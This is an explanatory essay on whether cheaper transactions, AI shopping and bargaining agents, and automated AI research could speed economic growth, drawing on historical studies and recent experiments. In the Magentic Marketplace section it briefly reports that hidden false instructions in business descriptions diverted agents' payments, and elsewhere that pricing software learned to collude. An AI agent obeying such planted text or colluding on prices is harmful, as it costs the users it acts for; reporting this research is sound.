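An 11% rise in trade also does not mean an 11% rise in wealth. Suppose translation saves a buyer effort worth 5% of the price. Buyers who were already importing save the full 5%. New buyers previously found the purchase not quite worth the effort, so they gain between nothing and 5%, or about 2.5% on average. If they add 10.9% to sales, their gain is 0.3% of the original sales, which brings the total gain to 5.3%.

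The argument for an economic singularity depends on trades that nobody makes today. When transaction costs fall a little, new trades add very little, because their gains barely exceed the cost of arranging them. They matter much more if costs fall a long way, as they might with AI agents, because people can then make trades that would previously have cost far more to arrange than they were worth.

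### The internet boom that ended

If the internet made thousands of markets work better at once, the gains should appear in national statistics. Output per hour in American business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, nearly 3% from 1995 to 2004, and about 1.3% over the following decade. By 2004, Americans were producing about 13% more per hour than they would have if growth had stayed at 1.5%. Growth then fell back to roughly its old rate, as it does after a level effect.

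Cheaper transactions probably caused only part of this boom. Online comparison did make life insurance cheaper, for example, according to research described by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. But online sales made up less than 1% of American retail sales in 2000 and only about 2% in 2004. They grew to more than 10% by 2020, mostly during years of slow productivity growth.

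Most economists give more weight to computers themselves. Chips improved very quickly, other firms bought more computers as prices fell, and retailers and wholesalers reorganised their stock control and deliveries around computers. This reorganisation also lowered some transaction costs, because a chain that tracks every sale can reorder goods without anyone phoning a supplier.

The boom may have ended because firms had already made the most profitable changes, which would make it a one-off gain. Consistent with this, the economist John Fernald found that productivity growth slowed before the financial crisis of 2008, mainly in industries that produce information technology or use it heavily.

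Statisticians may also have missed some growth, because search engines, maps and other free services are valuable but hardly count towards GDP. This seems very unlikely to explain the whole slowdown, though, because the missed gains would have had to grow by about a sixth of output within ten years.

The largest gains may also take decades, because firms first have to reorganise and retrain people. *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade*, from the American economic research organisation NBER, mentions the same argument about machine learning, which had hardly affected national productivity when eBay's researchers did their work. The argument is plausible, since factories took decades to make good use of electricity, but people can use it to explain away almost any disappointing figure.

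### Half the economy arranges trades

The United States spent a growing share of its output on transactions even as they got cheaper. Wallis and North (1986), in *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970*, estimated that the share almost doubled in a century.

Wallis and North define a buyer's transaction costs as all the costs the buyer bears that do not go to the seller. For a house, these include a lawyer's fee and the weekends spent looking at other houses. A seller's transaction costs are those, such as advertising, that the seller would not bear if he were selling to himself. Wallis and North could count only what people pay for, so their figures include the lawyer's fee but not the weekends.

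Wallis and North (1988), in *Should Transaction Costs be Subtracted from Gross National Product?*, break down total transaction costs. They began with everything that shops, wholesalers, banks, insurers and estate agents use. In other industries, they added the wages of people who mainly buy, sell, supervise or process information, including managers, foremen, clerks and accountants. They left out transport because they considered a sofa in a living room a different product from one in a shop.

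| Share of US output | 1870 | 1900 | 1930 | 1950 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 16.1% | 19.2% | 18.7% | 21.9% | 18.3% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 4.2% | 8.0% | 12.6% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Transaction jobs in other private industries | 2.2% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| Government | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Total | 24.2% | 32.1% | 40.8% | 44.6% | 46.7% |

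A broader count, which treats all defence spending as a cost of protecting property, rises from 26% to 55%. Transaction jobs inside ordinary firms grew fastest. The country had 0.9 million clerical workers in 1900 and 14.2 million in 1970, while the whole labour force less than tripled.

Over the same century, many individual transactions became much cheaper. A three-minute phone call from New York to San Francisco cost $20.70 in 1915 and less than $2 in 1970, even before allowing for inflation.

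### How solid the figures are

In a comment published with the 1986 paper, the economic historian Lance Davis showed that the trend depends on who counts as a transaction worker. In Wallis and North's data, these workers rose from 15% of the labour force in 1900 to 38% in 1970. Davis added farmers, who manage their own businesses, and removed clerks, some of whose work improves the product. With those changes, the share fell from 32% to 22% over the same period.

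His alternative is not a better estimate, since farmers spend much of their time in the fields and many clerks do little but handle transactions. But his point about job titles is good. A farmer who spends a third of his time managing appears in the census as a farmer. If three such farms merge, and one person manages full-time while the other two work the land, the census records a new manager even though the total amount of managing is the same. Wallis and North accept that part of the increase is work that people used to do for themselves without pay.

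The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Measuring Transaction Costs* (Wang, 2003) reports that the transaction sector grew from 32% of the Australian economy in 1911 to 60% in 1991. In Argentina it rose from 25% in 1930 to 35% in 1980, then stayed there until 1990.

Wallis and North's American series ends in 1970. A later study that Wang describes covers only commercial banks. Their transaction costs rose from 69% of income in 1934 to 85% in 1989, then fell to 77% in 1998. The study counts the interest banks pay as a transaction cost, so its figures probably reflect interest rates as much as the cost of doing business.

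The growing transaction sector inflated measured economic growth only slightly between 1870 and 1970. If people need more lawyers and brokers to obtain the same goods, they aren't any richer, so counting those services in GDP overstates growth. But businesses buy most of these services from one another or produce them internally, and GDP already leaves out such intermediate costs. When Wallis and North removed the remaining transaction services from GDP, annual growth over the period fell from 3.50% to 3.43%.

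### Why cheaper trades can cost more in total

Total spending on transactions is the cost per transaction multiplied by the number of transactions. If the cost halves, spending rises if the number more than doubles and falls if it less than doubles. The direction therefore depends on the elasticity, the percentage by which the number of transactions increases when their cost falls by 1%.

| Elasticity | Number of trades after the cost halves | Total spending |
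|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

Wallis and North's own explanation of the growth fits the last row. Cheap transport and large factories let people buy from strangers far away, which takes more checking, clearer contracts and more enforcement than buying from a neighbour. They also attribute the growth to government, which they think became easier to use for changing property rights in ways that imposed new costs on everyone else. They did not test these explanations against each other.

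Spending more on transactions can also save money elsewhere. In one of Davis's examples, a firm needs to keep stock, so it makes two widgets for every one it sells. If each widget costs $10 to make, each sale costs $20. A middleman offers to hold stock for many firms at once, charging $5 a sale. The firm now makes only one widget per sale, and its total cost falls to $15. Everybody is better off, even though transaction spending has risen from nothing to a third of the total.

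The share can rise even if people don't trade more. Suppose a shirt costs $80 to make and $20 to sell. If better machines cut the production cost to $20 and better communications cut the selling cost to $10, the selling cost halves, but its share of the total rises from 20% to 33%. Manufacturing productivity grew quickly in this period, so this effect probably explains some of the American trend.

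The size of the sector is therefore a poor guide to how much an economy could save. In theory, moving all of its resources into production in 1970 would have raised the output of everything else by almost 90%, but communication had become cheaper over the previous century without freeing any such resources. The gains came from what people could make and buy once they traded more.

### Level effects, and what else might have happened

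In the cotton, fish and Indian grain markets, people gained by moving existing goods to where others wanted them more. Such gains stop growing once the price gaps close. On this evidence, cheaper exchange has level effects, typically worth 5–20% of income or sales in the markets it directly affects, and much less for a whole country.

But most of these studies could not have detected a growth effect even if there was one. The telegraph raised cotton exports by 172 bales a day, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 72 bales. If the cable had also raised the long-run growth of exports by half a percentage point a year, this would have added only about two bales a day by the end of Steinwender's data. She lists slower effects that she did not measure. For example, cotton traders developed futures contracts a few years later, and other researchers argue that the telegraph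 helped production technology spread between countries.

A longer study might not solve the problem. Jensen compared places with phones to places without them, and Donaldson made a similar comparison between districts. If a railway helps someone in one district invent a better plough, farmers in other districts will eventually use it too. Incomes then rise in every district, so comparing districts does not reveal the gain. Ideas spread in this way, so these methods are worst at detecting the one effect that could raise growth permanently.

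These studies also could not have tested whether cheaper trade can make a whole economy's growth jump, as it does in Kelly's model when separate markets merge. New York and Liverpool already belonged to one large market, and Kerala's sardine trade was too small to have that effect.

The long American record includes both slow effects and effects that spread through the economy. Telegraphs, telephones, railways and computers all made exchange cheaper, yet income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870 with no lasting acceleration. This rules out a large effect on the growth rate unless something else was slowing growth at the same time, which may have happened because ideas seem to get harder to find. A country whose income rises 10% from cheaper exchange every 20 years grows about half a percentage point a year faster for as long as the improvements continue. A series of such one-time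 gains may have helped keep American growth at 2% when it would otherwise have declined.

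## AI agents that search, bargain and contract

Telegraphs and phones carried messages faster, but people still had to read them, compare offers and haggle. AI agents could take over that work. Shahidi and colleagues argue that many transaction costs are labour costs, because they consist of somebody's time. If software can do the work for the price of computing power, the cost of using a market could fall much further than it did with cables or railways.

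They expect AI agents to catch on first where people already pay a go-between, such as an estate agent or a headhunter, or rely on a large matching site. In these markets the stakes are high, there are many options to check, and one side often has far more practice than the other. A family may buy a house once in ten years, from professionals who sell houses every week. An AI agent that has learned from millions of sales could make up for the family's inexperience. It could also negotiate more patiently than a person, for example by starting in January 2026 on a rental for the summer of 2027.

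Agents might also attempt things that nobody bothers with today. To get a sink fixed, an agent could work out what is wrong, find the part, compare plumbers and book a visit. Shahidi and colleagues think these new tasks may matter more than making existing trades at lower cost.

The chapter *The Coasean Singularity?* leaves the net effect on welfare for future evidence to settle. It discusses how markets would work, not how fast economies would grow.

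### Firms that shrink and firms that swallow everything

Cheap agents should change what a firm makes and what it buys. Suppose a manufacturer can make a part for $105, including $10 of management. A supplier charges $90, but finding the supplier, agreeing terms and checking quality add $30, for a total of $120, so the manufacturer makes the part itself. If agents cut the $30 to $10, the supplier's part costs $100 in all and the manufacturer should buy it. But if agents also cut the cost of management from $10 to $2, making the part costs $97 and the manufacturer should keep making it.

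*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) takes seriously the possibility that firms made up of AI agents could grow larger than human firms. Human firms stop growing partly because managers can absorb only so much information and employees may shirk. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build agents that don't shirk. What one copy of an agent learns on the job can also be used to improve all the others.

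Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As it gets cheaper to hold different capabilities together, the economy switches suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large firms that each work across many industries. This is a real threshold in the structure of firms, but output need not jump there. Hadfield and Koh call the effect on welfare unclear, since a large firm may still face strong competition.

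### Markets that used to be too much work

Economists have designed some markets that work well in theory but require too much of their participants. One is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each job-seeker applies to his favourite employer. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants it has room for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. Employers can drop an earlier applicant for a better one, and the process continues until no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to what they got, and job-seekers cannot do better by lying about their preferences.

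Everyone has to rank all the options. Putting 1,000 jobs in order takes at least about 8,500 pairwise comparisons, or about 24 hours of work at ten seconds each. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent could instead infer a person's ranking from a written description of what they want and from their past choices. A house-hunter who keeps picking homes near parks may care about greenery without having said so.

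Agents could also ask questions that people find awkward. A job applicant may not ask about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will conclude. If every applicant's agent asks every permitted question, the employer can no longer infer anything about an applicant from the question.

### When cheap search backfires

Shahidi and colleagues are about as interested in what could go wrong. Their clearest example is congestion. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 1,000 employers have one vacancy each. If everyone sends ten applications, the average employer needs 50 minutes to read them at five minutes each. If agents send 500 for each person, the employer needs nearly 42 hours, and there are still only 1,000 jobs. The employer can use an agent to read them, but an application no longer shows that the applicant is keen. Websites may have to charge for posts and applications so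 that they indicate real interest again. The best level of transaction costs is therefore probably above zero.

Many economists expected the internet to make prices converge because anyone could compare them, but prices mostly didn't. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they still had reason to limit their searching. Agents would do the searching for them, but this would also give sellers a stronger reason to obscure their prices. Better matching may even raise some prices, since a buyer whose agent has found exactly the right tent is less willing to settle for a cheaper one.

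The hardest problem may be that agents misread what people want. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain, but a buyer may care about dozens of things. If an agent understands each criterion correctly 98% of the time, it gets two criteria right in 96% of cases but all thirty right in only 55%. Hadfield and Koh cite a model by Annie Liang in which, when enough traits matter, people do better by meeting just two potential partners in person than by letting imperfect AI copies of themselves search an unlimited pool.

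Hadfield and Koh add that such mistakes could distort prices for everyone. If a million buyers each misjudge a product's value by about 10%, independently of one another, the average error is only about 0.01%. But if they all use the same model and it favours one brand, the average error stays at 10%, and the brand's price stops reflecting what people want. Pricing software can also learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to collude. It has done so in simulations, and there is evidence that it has at German petrol stations.

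### Nineteen ping-pong balls

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was an experiment in which AI agents traded real goods. In December 2025, the AI company recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had its model Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel, with no further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The goods sold included 19 ping-pong balls and a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

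Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, but people exchanged goods from only one run. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

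The people with the weaker agent hardly seemed to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 preferred those of the Haiku run. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus to make chance an unlikely explanation, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate preference.

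For economic growth, prices matter less than the number of deals. When a better agent gets $3 more for a seller, the buyer has $3 less and society is no richer, so paying for a stronger agent may be rational for each person but wasteful for society. Hadfield and Koh have a worse worry, that agents may bargain so hard that they lose deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller would accept $40 and a buyer would pay $60, but the seller's agent refuses anything below $55 and the buyer's agent refuses anything above $45. They make no deal, and the $20 gain is lost. Project Deal showed no sign of this, since telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on sales or prices.

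The experiment shows that agents can trade for people, and 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. But it had no comparison run in which people did their own haggling, so we can't know how much the agents lowered transaction costs or how many of the 186 deals would not have happened without them. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and none was trying to cheat.

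### A hundred restaurants

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built an artificial market, mostly at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. All of them were AI agents. A customer's agent might have to find a Mexican restaurant with a particular dish and outdoor seating, at the lowest price. Its score was

U = V·F − P

where P is the price paid, V is twice the average price of the order, and F is 1 if the restaurant offers everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. For an order that costs $20 on average, paying $18 at a suitable restaurant gains the customer $22. Paying $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $18.

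When the market showed each agent the three best matches, agents running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. They did less well when they had to write their own searches. Increasing the number of search results from three to 100 lowered customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

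Every model also accepted the first offer it received 60–100% of the time, and almost never the third. In such a market, a restaurant gains more from answering quickly than from cooking well or charging less. False instructions hidden in a restaurant's description often diverted all payments by agents running on GPT-4o, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly every trick.

These models are more than a year old, and the best current ones are much more capable, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's agents. Bansal and colleagues also suspect that the way they set up the market caused part of the harm from extra choice. The lesson more likely to last is that an agent with access to a bigger market won't necessarily use it well.

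### Black Friday

The payments company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders by AI agents from Black Friday, 27 November 2026, to Cyber Monday, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). This was the first big shopping weekend since Meta released its Muse agent in September. Stripe had processed $40 billion of payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier, so agents accounted for roughly one dollar in 2,000.

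Purchases by AI agents grew extremely fast from almost nothing. FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026) reports that agent purchases through Stripe reached 115 times their 1 September level during the Black Friday and Cyber Monday sales. This implies that agent purchases were worth some tens of thousands of dollars a day at the start of September. On a different network, the shops that Forter screens for fraud, agents placed 197 times as many orders as in the 2025 peak season, according to Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026). Ten more doublings would take agents from one dollar in 2,000 to about half of all spending, so today's tiny share doesn't rule out a rapid change. But people's willingness to delegate may limit it. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task, but only 23% trust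 it to handle transactions.

The average agent order on Forter's network was worth $218, compared with $98 for orders people placed themselves. People may be delegating purchases that take more effort, such as travel, where agents' orders averaged $509 over three months. In late November, agents placed 80% of their orders by clicking through a shop's ordinary web pages, up from 15% in early September. So far, then, most agents shop much as a person would, presumably paying the listed price, and use none of the new market designs.

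These figures also don't show how many of the purchases were new. If an agent books a flight that its owner would have booked anyway, the owner saves perhaps half an hour and the airline sells no more seats. Agents can also add transaction costs of their own. Landymore notes that they cost more to run than chatbots, and that Meta hopes to pay for Muse by charging fees on purchases.

### A ceiling on the savings

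Shahidi and colleagues do not estimate how much output could rise, but some simple arithmetic, which is not theirs, gives a ceiling for part of the gain. If an economy spends a share s of its resources on transacting, freeing all of them for production multiplies output by at most

1/(1 − s)

If s is 0.5, slightly above Wallis and North's estimate for the United States in 1970, output doubles. Here is how that would affect an economy that otherwise grows by 2% a year.

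| Share spent on transacting | Output multiplied by | Annual growth if the change takes 10 years | If it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 25% | 1.33 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| 75% | 4 | 15.9% | 8.9% |

Growth of 8.9% a year for a decade would be exceptional for a rich country, about as fast as Japan grew in its best two decades. Afterwards growth would return to 2%. To reach Nordhaus's threshold of 20% growth a year, the economy would have to free half its resources in less than four years, or 83% of them over a decade.

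The real savings would almost certainly be smaller. Much of Wallis and North's transaction sector consists of shops, warehouses, police and courts, which agents cannot replace by bargaining well. Eliminating the whole cost would double output, but if agents eliminated 60% of it, output would rise by 60%. These gains also depend on the displaced clerks and brokers finding other jobs in which they are equally productive.

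### Trades nobody makes today

The ceiling leaves out trades that nobody attempts now, and these could be worth more than the savings on what people already do.

In this example, 100 possible trades have gains that range evenly from $0 to $100 before the cost of arranging them. People make a trade only if its gain exceeds that cost. The cost of arranging a trade then falls to zero.

| Cost per trade before | Trades people made | Savings on those trades | Gains from new trades |
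|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 90 | $900 | $50 |
| $60 | 40 | $2,400 | $1,800 |
| $90 | 10 | $900 | $4,050 |

New trades hardly matter in a market that already works well, but in one that barely exists they are worth more than four times the savings. The argument for a Coasean singularity therefore depends on there being many markets like the one in the last row, and sales figures don't show how many there are. Few people would haggle with a colleague over $3, so the ping-pong ball deal was probably a new trade, but it can't have made anyone much better off. If most of the missing trades are like this, millions of them would add little to output.

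Lower coordination costs can also raise output above the ceiling by changing how people work. In the example based on Becker and Murphy's theory, the best team of 25 specialists loses half of its gross output to coordination, so the ceiling allows output to double at most. Halving the cost of coordination is enough to double output, because the best team grows to 100 people. Halving the cost again doubles output again, while coordination still takes half of gross output.

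Cutting a cost that is already near zero could still produce growth, because the cost can halve many times without reaching zero. If output doubled with each halving, a halving every ten years would mean growth of 7% a year. But the best team size quadruples with each halving, and the benefits of specialisation surely run out long before one team includes everybody alive.

### A bigger market for ideas

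New trades and larger teams raise only the level of output. Agents might also raise its growth rate by pushing the economy past a market-size threshold, as canals and railways may have done in Kelly's account.

Most businesses in a modern economy are already connected, so agents would have to connect something that is still separate. Networks of people who learn from each other are plausible candidates, because language, distance and the effort of finding the right expert keep many of them apart. Kelly's formula for learning by imitation suggests how much connecting them could raise growth. With his example values, in which learners fall 30% short of their teacher on average, a network of a million innovators improves its skills by about 19% per generation. Merging a thousand such networks into one with a billion innovators would raise this to about 31%. With 25-year generations, annual growth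 would rise from 0.7% to 1.1%.

That is a growth effect, but a small one given that this may be the largest merger possible. In Kelly's formula, size has a strong effect only when networks are small, and few networks today are small.

The recent experiments offer little support for a threshold. In Magentic Marketplace, more sellers made customers worse off. Project Deal involved a single market of 69 coworkers who could already have traded in person. On Black Friday, agents mostly bought from shops where people could already buy online themselves. The evidence that joining markets can make growth jump is still mainly historical and, as with the Song boom, ambiguous.

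### Cheaper deals between researchers

Research also involves many transactions. A laboratory has to find collaborators, license patents, obtain data and materials, and agree on who gets credit. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) extends this to AI researchers. Science will probably remain collaborative even if AI does much of it, and agents working for different organisations would need a way to pay each other for resources. This is a reason to expect lower transaction costs to matter for research, but the size of the effect remains unclear.

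Suppose scientists spend 30% of their time on such tasks and agents free all of it. Research effort immediately rises by 43%. As in the example of the government that doubles its research workforce, knowledge grows faster for a while, here by 2.9% a year instead of 2%, and then its growth gradually slows. After 35 years it still grows by 2.35% a year, so most people alive at the time would mistake this level effect for a permanent rise in the growth rate.

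Agents could raise growth permanently if they reduced duplicated research, and so raised the exponent λ in Jones's idea production function. In the long run, knowledge grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, where β measures diminishing returns. If β is 1 and the workforce grows by 2% a year, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.75 lifts long-run growth from 1% to 1.5%. Agents might raise λ by telling every scientist who else is working on the same problem. They would help less when rivals already know about each other and are racing for the same patent.

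Even in theory, growth could at most double if λ starts at 0.5, because λ cannot exceed 1. The effect would vanish if the research workforce stopped growing. History also gives some reason for doubt, since telephones and online search made it far easier to find out what others were doing, without a lasting increase in the growth of American incomes.

Agents could also help existing inventions spread. If firms typically adopt the best methods 20 years late and those methods improve by 2% a year, cutting the delay to five years would give a one-time gain in output of about 35%. But inventors build on what they have learned from others, so quicker copying may also bring forward the next improvement. In Kelly's formula, the speed of copying matters much more than the size of the network. If the million innovators needed five years for each round of learning instead of 25, their skills would grow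 by 3.5% a year instead of 0.7%. But people in a hurry may learn less well, and if they fell 49% short of their teachers instead of 30%, progress would stop.

In all these cases, agents help human researchers find, pay and learn from one another, and the number of people sets a limit. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of agents doing the research themselves, and note that in modern growth models this leads to explosive growth unless returns to research diminish steeply.

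## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems that did the research themselves would not be limited by the number of human researchers. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote this sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but dispute the word "unquestionably", because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

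Suppose the first such machine designs a successor that is 10% better. The successor designs a machine that is 5% better than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on, halving each time. The machines never get more than about 21% better than the first, however quickly the rounds follow one another. If every machine instead designed a successor 10% better than itself, quality would grow without limit. Good gave a reason to expect many rounds of improvement but didn't explain why the gains wouldn't shrink.

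Cunningham and colleagues also separate two ideas that people often confuse. AI research is automatable once AI can make improvements as well as human researchers, at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. A laboratory could automate all its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Its progress could also start to accelerate while people were still doing much of the work.

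### Four loops through the economy

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out how much automation it would take for growth to feed on itself. Their condition is

fY + fS/bS + fH/bH + fA/((1 − a)·bA) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks that AI does in one part of the economy: producing goods and services (Y), software research (S), hardware research (H) and all other research (A). Each b measures how fast ideas get harder to find in one kind of research, as β does in Jones's idea production function. The labour share of income, 1 − a, is about 0.6.

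One way to understand the formula is to think of AI as a workforce whose size is the number of chips, times the performance of each chip, times the efficiency of the software. If this workforce grows by 1 percent, effort in software research rises by fS percent, and software eventually gets fS/bS percent better. Chips improve by fH/bH percent in the same way. Other research raises productivity by fA/bA percent, and because a more productive economy also builds more machines, output rises by 1/(1 − a) times as much. AI's direct work in production adds another fY percent to output, and the extra output pays for more chips.

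All four gains enlarge the AI workforce. If an initial 1% increase in that workforce produces gains that add up to more than 1%, each round of growth is larger than the last.

| Part of the economy | b | Contribution if AI does 10% of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods and services | none | 0.10 |
| Software research | 1 | 0.10 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| All other research | 3.1 | 0.05 |
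| Total | | 0.75 |

At 10% automation, the feedback loops are too weak to make growth explosive, but at about 13% their combined strength reaches 1, the threshold between steady and explosive growth. If AI works only in software and hardware research, it has to do about 17% of the tasks in both to reach that threshold. If it works only in software research, the total is exactly 1 when AI does all the tasks.

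Hardware matters so much because chips have improved a lot relative to the research effort that went into them. Doubling that effort eventually makes chips 32 times better (b = 0.2), while doubling research effort in the rest of the economy raises productivity there by only 25% (b = 3.1).

A threshold of 13% is harder to reach than it sounds, because in a formula of this kind AI's share of the tasks is also its share of the spending on them. For production alone, AI would have to earn 13% of what the world now pays for labour, or about 8% of world output.

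Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work everywhere else. The model reaches a singularity within six years. In the formula, software research contributes 1 and the rest of the economy adds another 0.33. Hardware research accounts for three quarters of that 0.33.

The result depends heavily on the software number, bS. If it were 1.5 instead of 1, the same automation would give a total of 0.99 and no explosion. The formula also includes no delays, whereas a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture. Only a few generations fit into six years, so Ord's point about the time each round takes matters here.

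The formula also leaves out bottlenecks, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Suppose the elasticity is ½ and AI does half the tasks in a research field. At first, 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to research effort. Once AI labour has grown ninefold, another 1% adds only 0.1%, because the human half of the work limits the total. But if AI has meanwhile taken over another quarter of the tasks, and people concentrate on the remaining quarter, 1% more AI labour again adds 0.5%. This is why Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result as long as automation advances fast enough. Finding out whether it will requires evidence from outside the model.

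### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues study only AI research, where the loop is faster than in the wider economy, and try to measure how strong it is now. The loop has three links.

The first link runs from research effort to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the time it takes to train a model as good as the 2019 language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, so the return is 1.

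The second link runs from efficiency to ability. The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates the index's response to training compute at 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. Better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute, so the paper uses 6.5 for efficiency too.

The last link runs from ability back to research effort, and nobody has measured it properly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore work out how strong it would have to be:

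1 × 6.5 × (research gain per point) > 1

Each additional point must raise research productivity by more than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than 15%.

For comparison, Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, AI's effect on programmers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In 2026, Anthropic employees reported producing about four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

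At 9%, each improvement leads to a further, smaller one. Suppose an outside breakthrough makes algorithms three times as efficient. Models gain about seven points, which raises research effort by 86% and eventually makes algorithms another 86% more efficient. Later rounds add less and less, and the total gain stops at about twelvefold, which is a very large level effect. At just over 15%, the seven points would triple research effort, which would triple efficiency again, and so on for as long as the three links held.

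The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on employees' own estimates. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk (METR, 2026). The sample was small, and people are bad at judging their own speed-up. In METR's own survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be just over 4% per point.

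The estimate could also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points. If productivity rose by only 30% over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, each of those six was worth about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### The same sum with faster algorithms

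The return to research is less certain than it looks because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year for the whole process, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* gives about six. Here is the same calculation for each estimate, keeping Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year.

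| Algorithmic progress per year | Return to research | Gain needed per point | Total research speed-up needed over the 16 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% | 11.7 times |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% | 8.7 times |
| 6 times | 1.6 | 9.4% | 4.5 times |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7.3% | 3.2 times |

(The percentages compound continuously.)

With tenfold progress, the threshold falls to about 7%, which reverses the conclusion: the reported fourfold speed-up would be more than enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. With sixfold progress, the speed-up falls just short. The conclusion is weak because it changes within the range of published estimates, so the table is better read as a list of the assumptions each outcome requires.

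Research effort may also have grown more than threefold a year. If it grew more than about 3.7-fold, the threshold would again exceed the observed gain, even with tenfold progress. Growth that fast is quite possible for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. At that pace, running these models would push total growth past 3.7-fold even if it made up only 3% of research spending. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the actual share.

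The two models can be combined, although neither paper does this. On the original estimates, 1% more efficient software raises research effort by about 0.56%, which is equivalent to AI doing 56% of software research in the formula of Davidson and colleagues. Making up the remaining 0.44 would require AI to do about 7% of the work in the rest of the economy, including hardware research. So even if software research cannot sustain an acceleration alone, it could contribute to one that also relies on chips and investment. That process would be slower because it involves factories and power stations.

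### What runs short inside a laboratory

All these calculations use the loop's strength at one moment. The loop would weaken if research ran short of something that AI could not supply, and the leading candidate is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train final models and 90% for experiments.

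How much this matters depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If a useful test needs a fixed fraction of the computing power of a full training run, a laboratory with a constant share of the world's chips can run between a sixth and a third fewer tests each year than the year before. If small tests are as informative as large ones, it can run 3.3 times as many each year as the year before.

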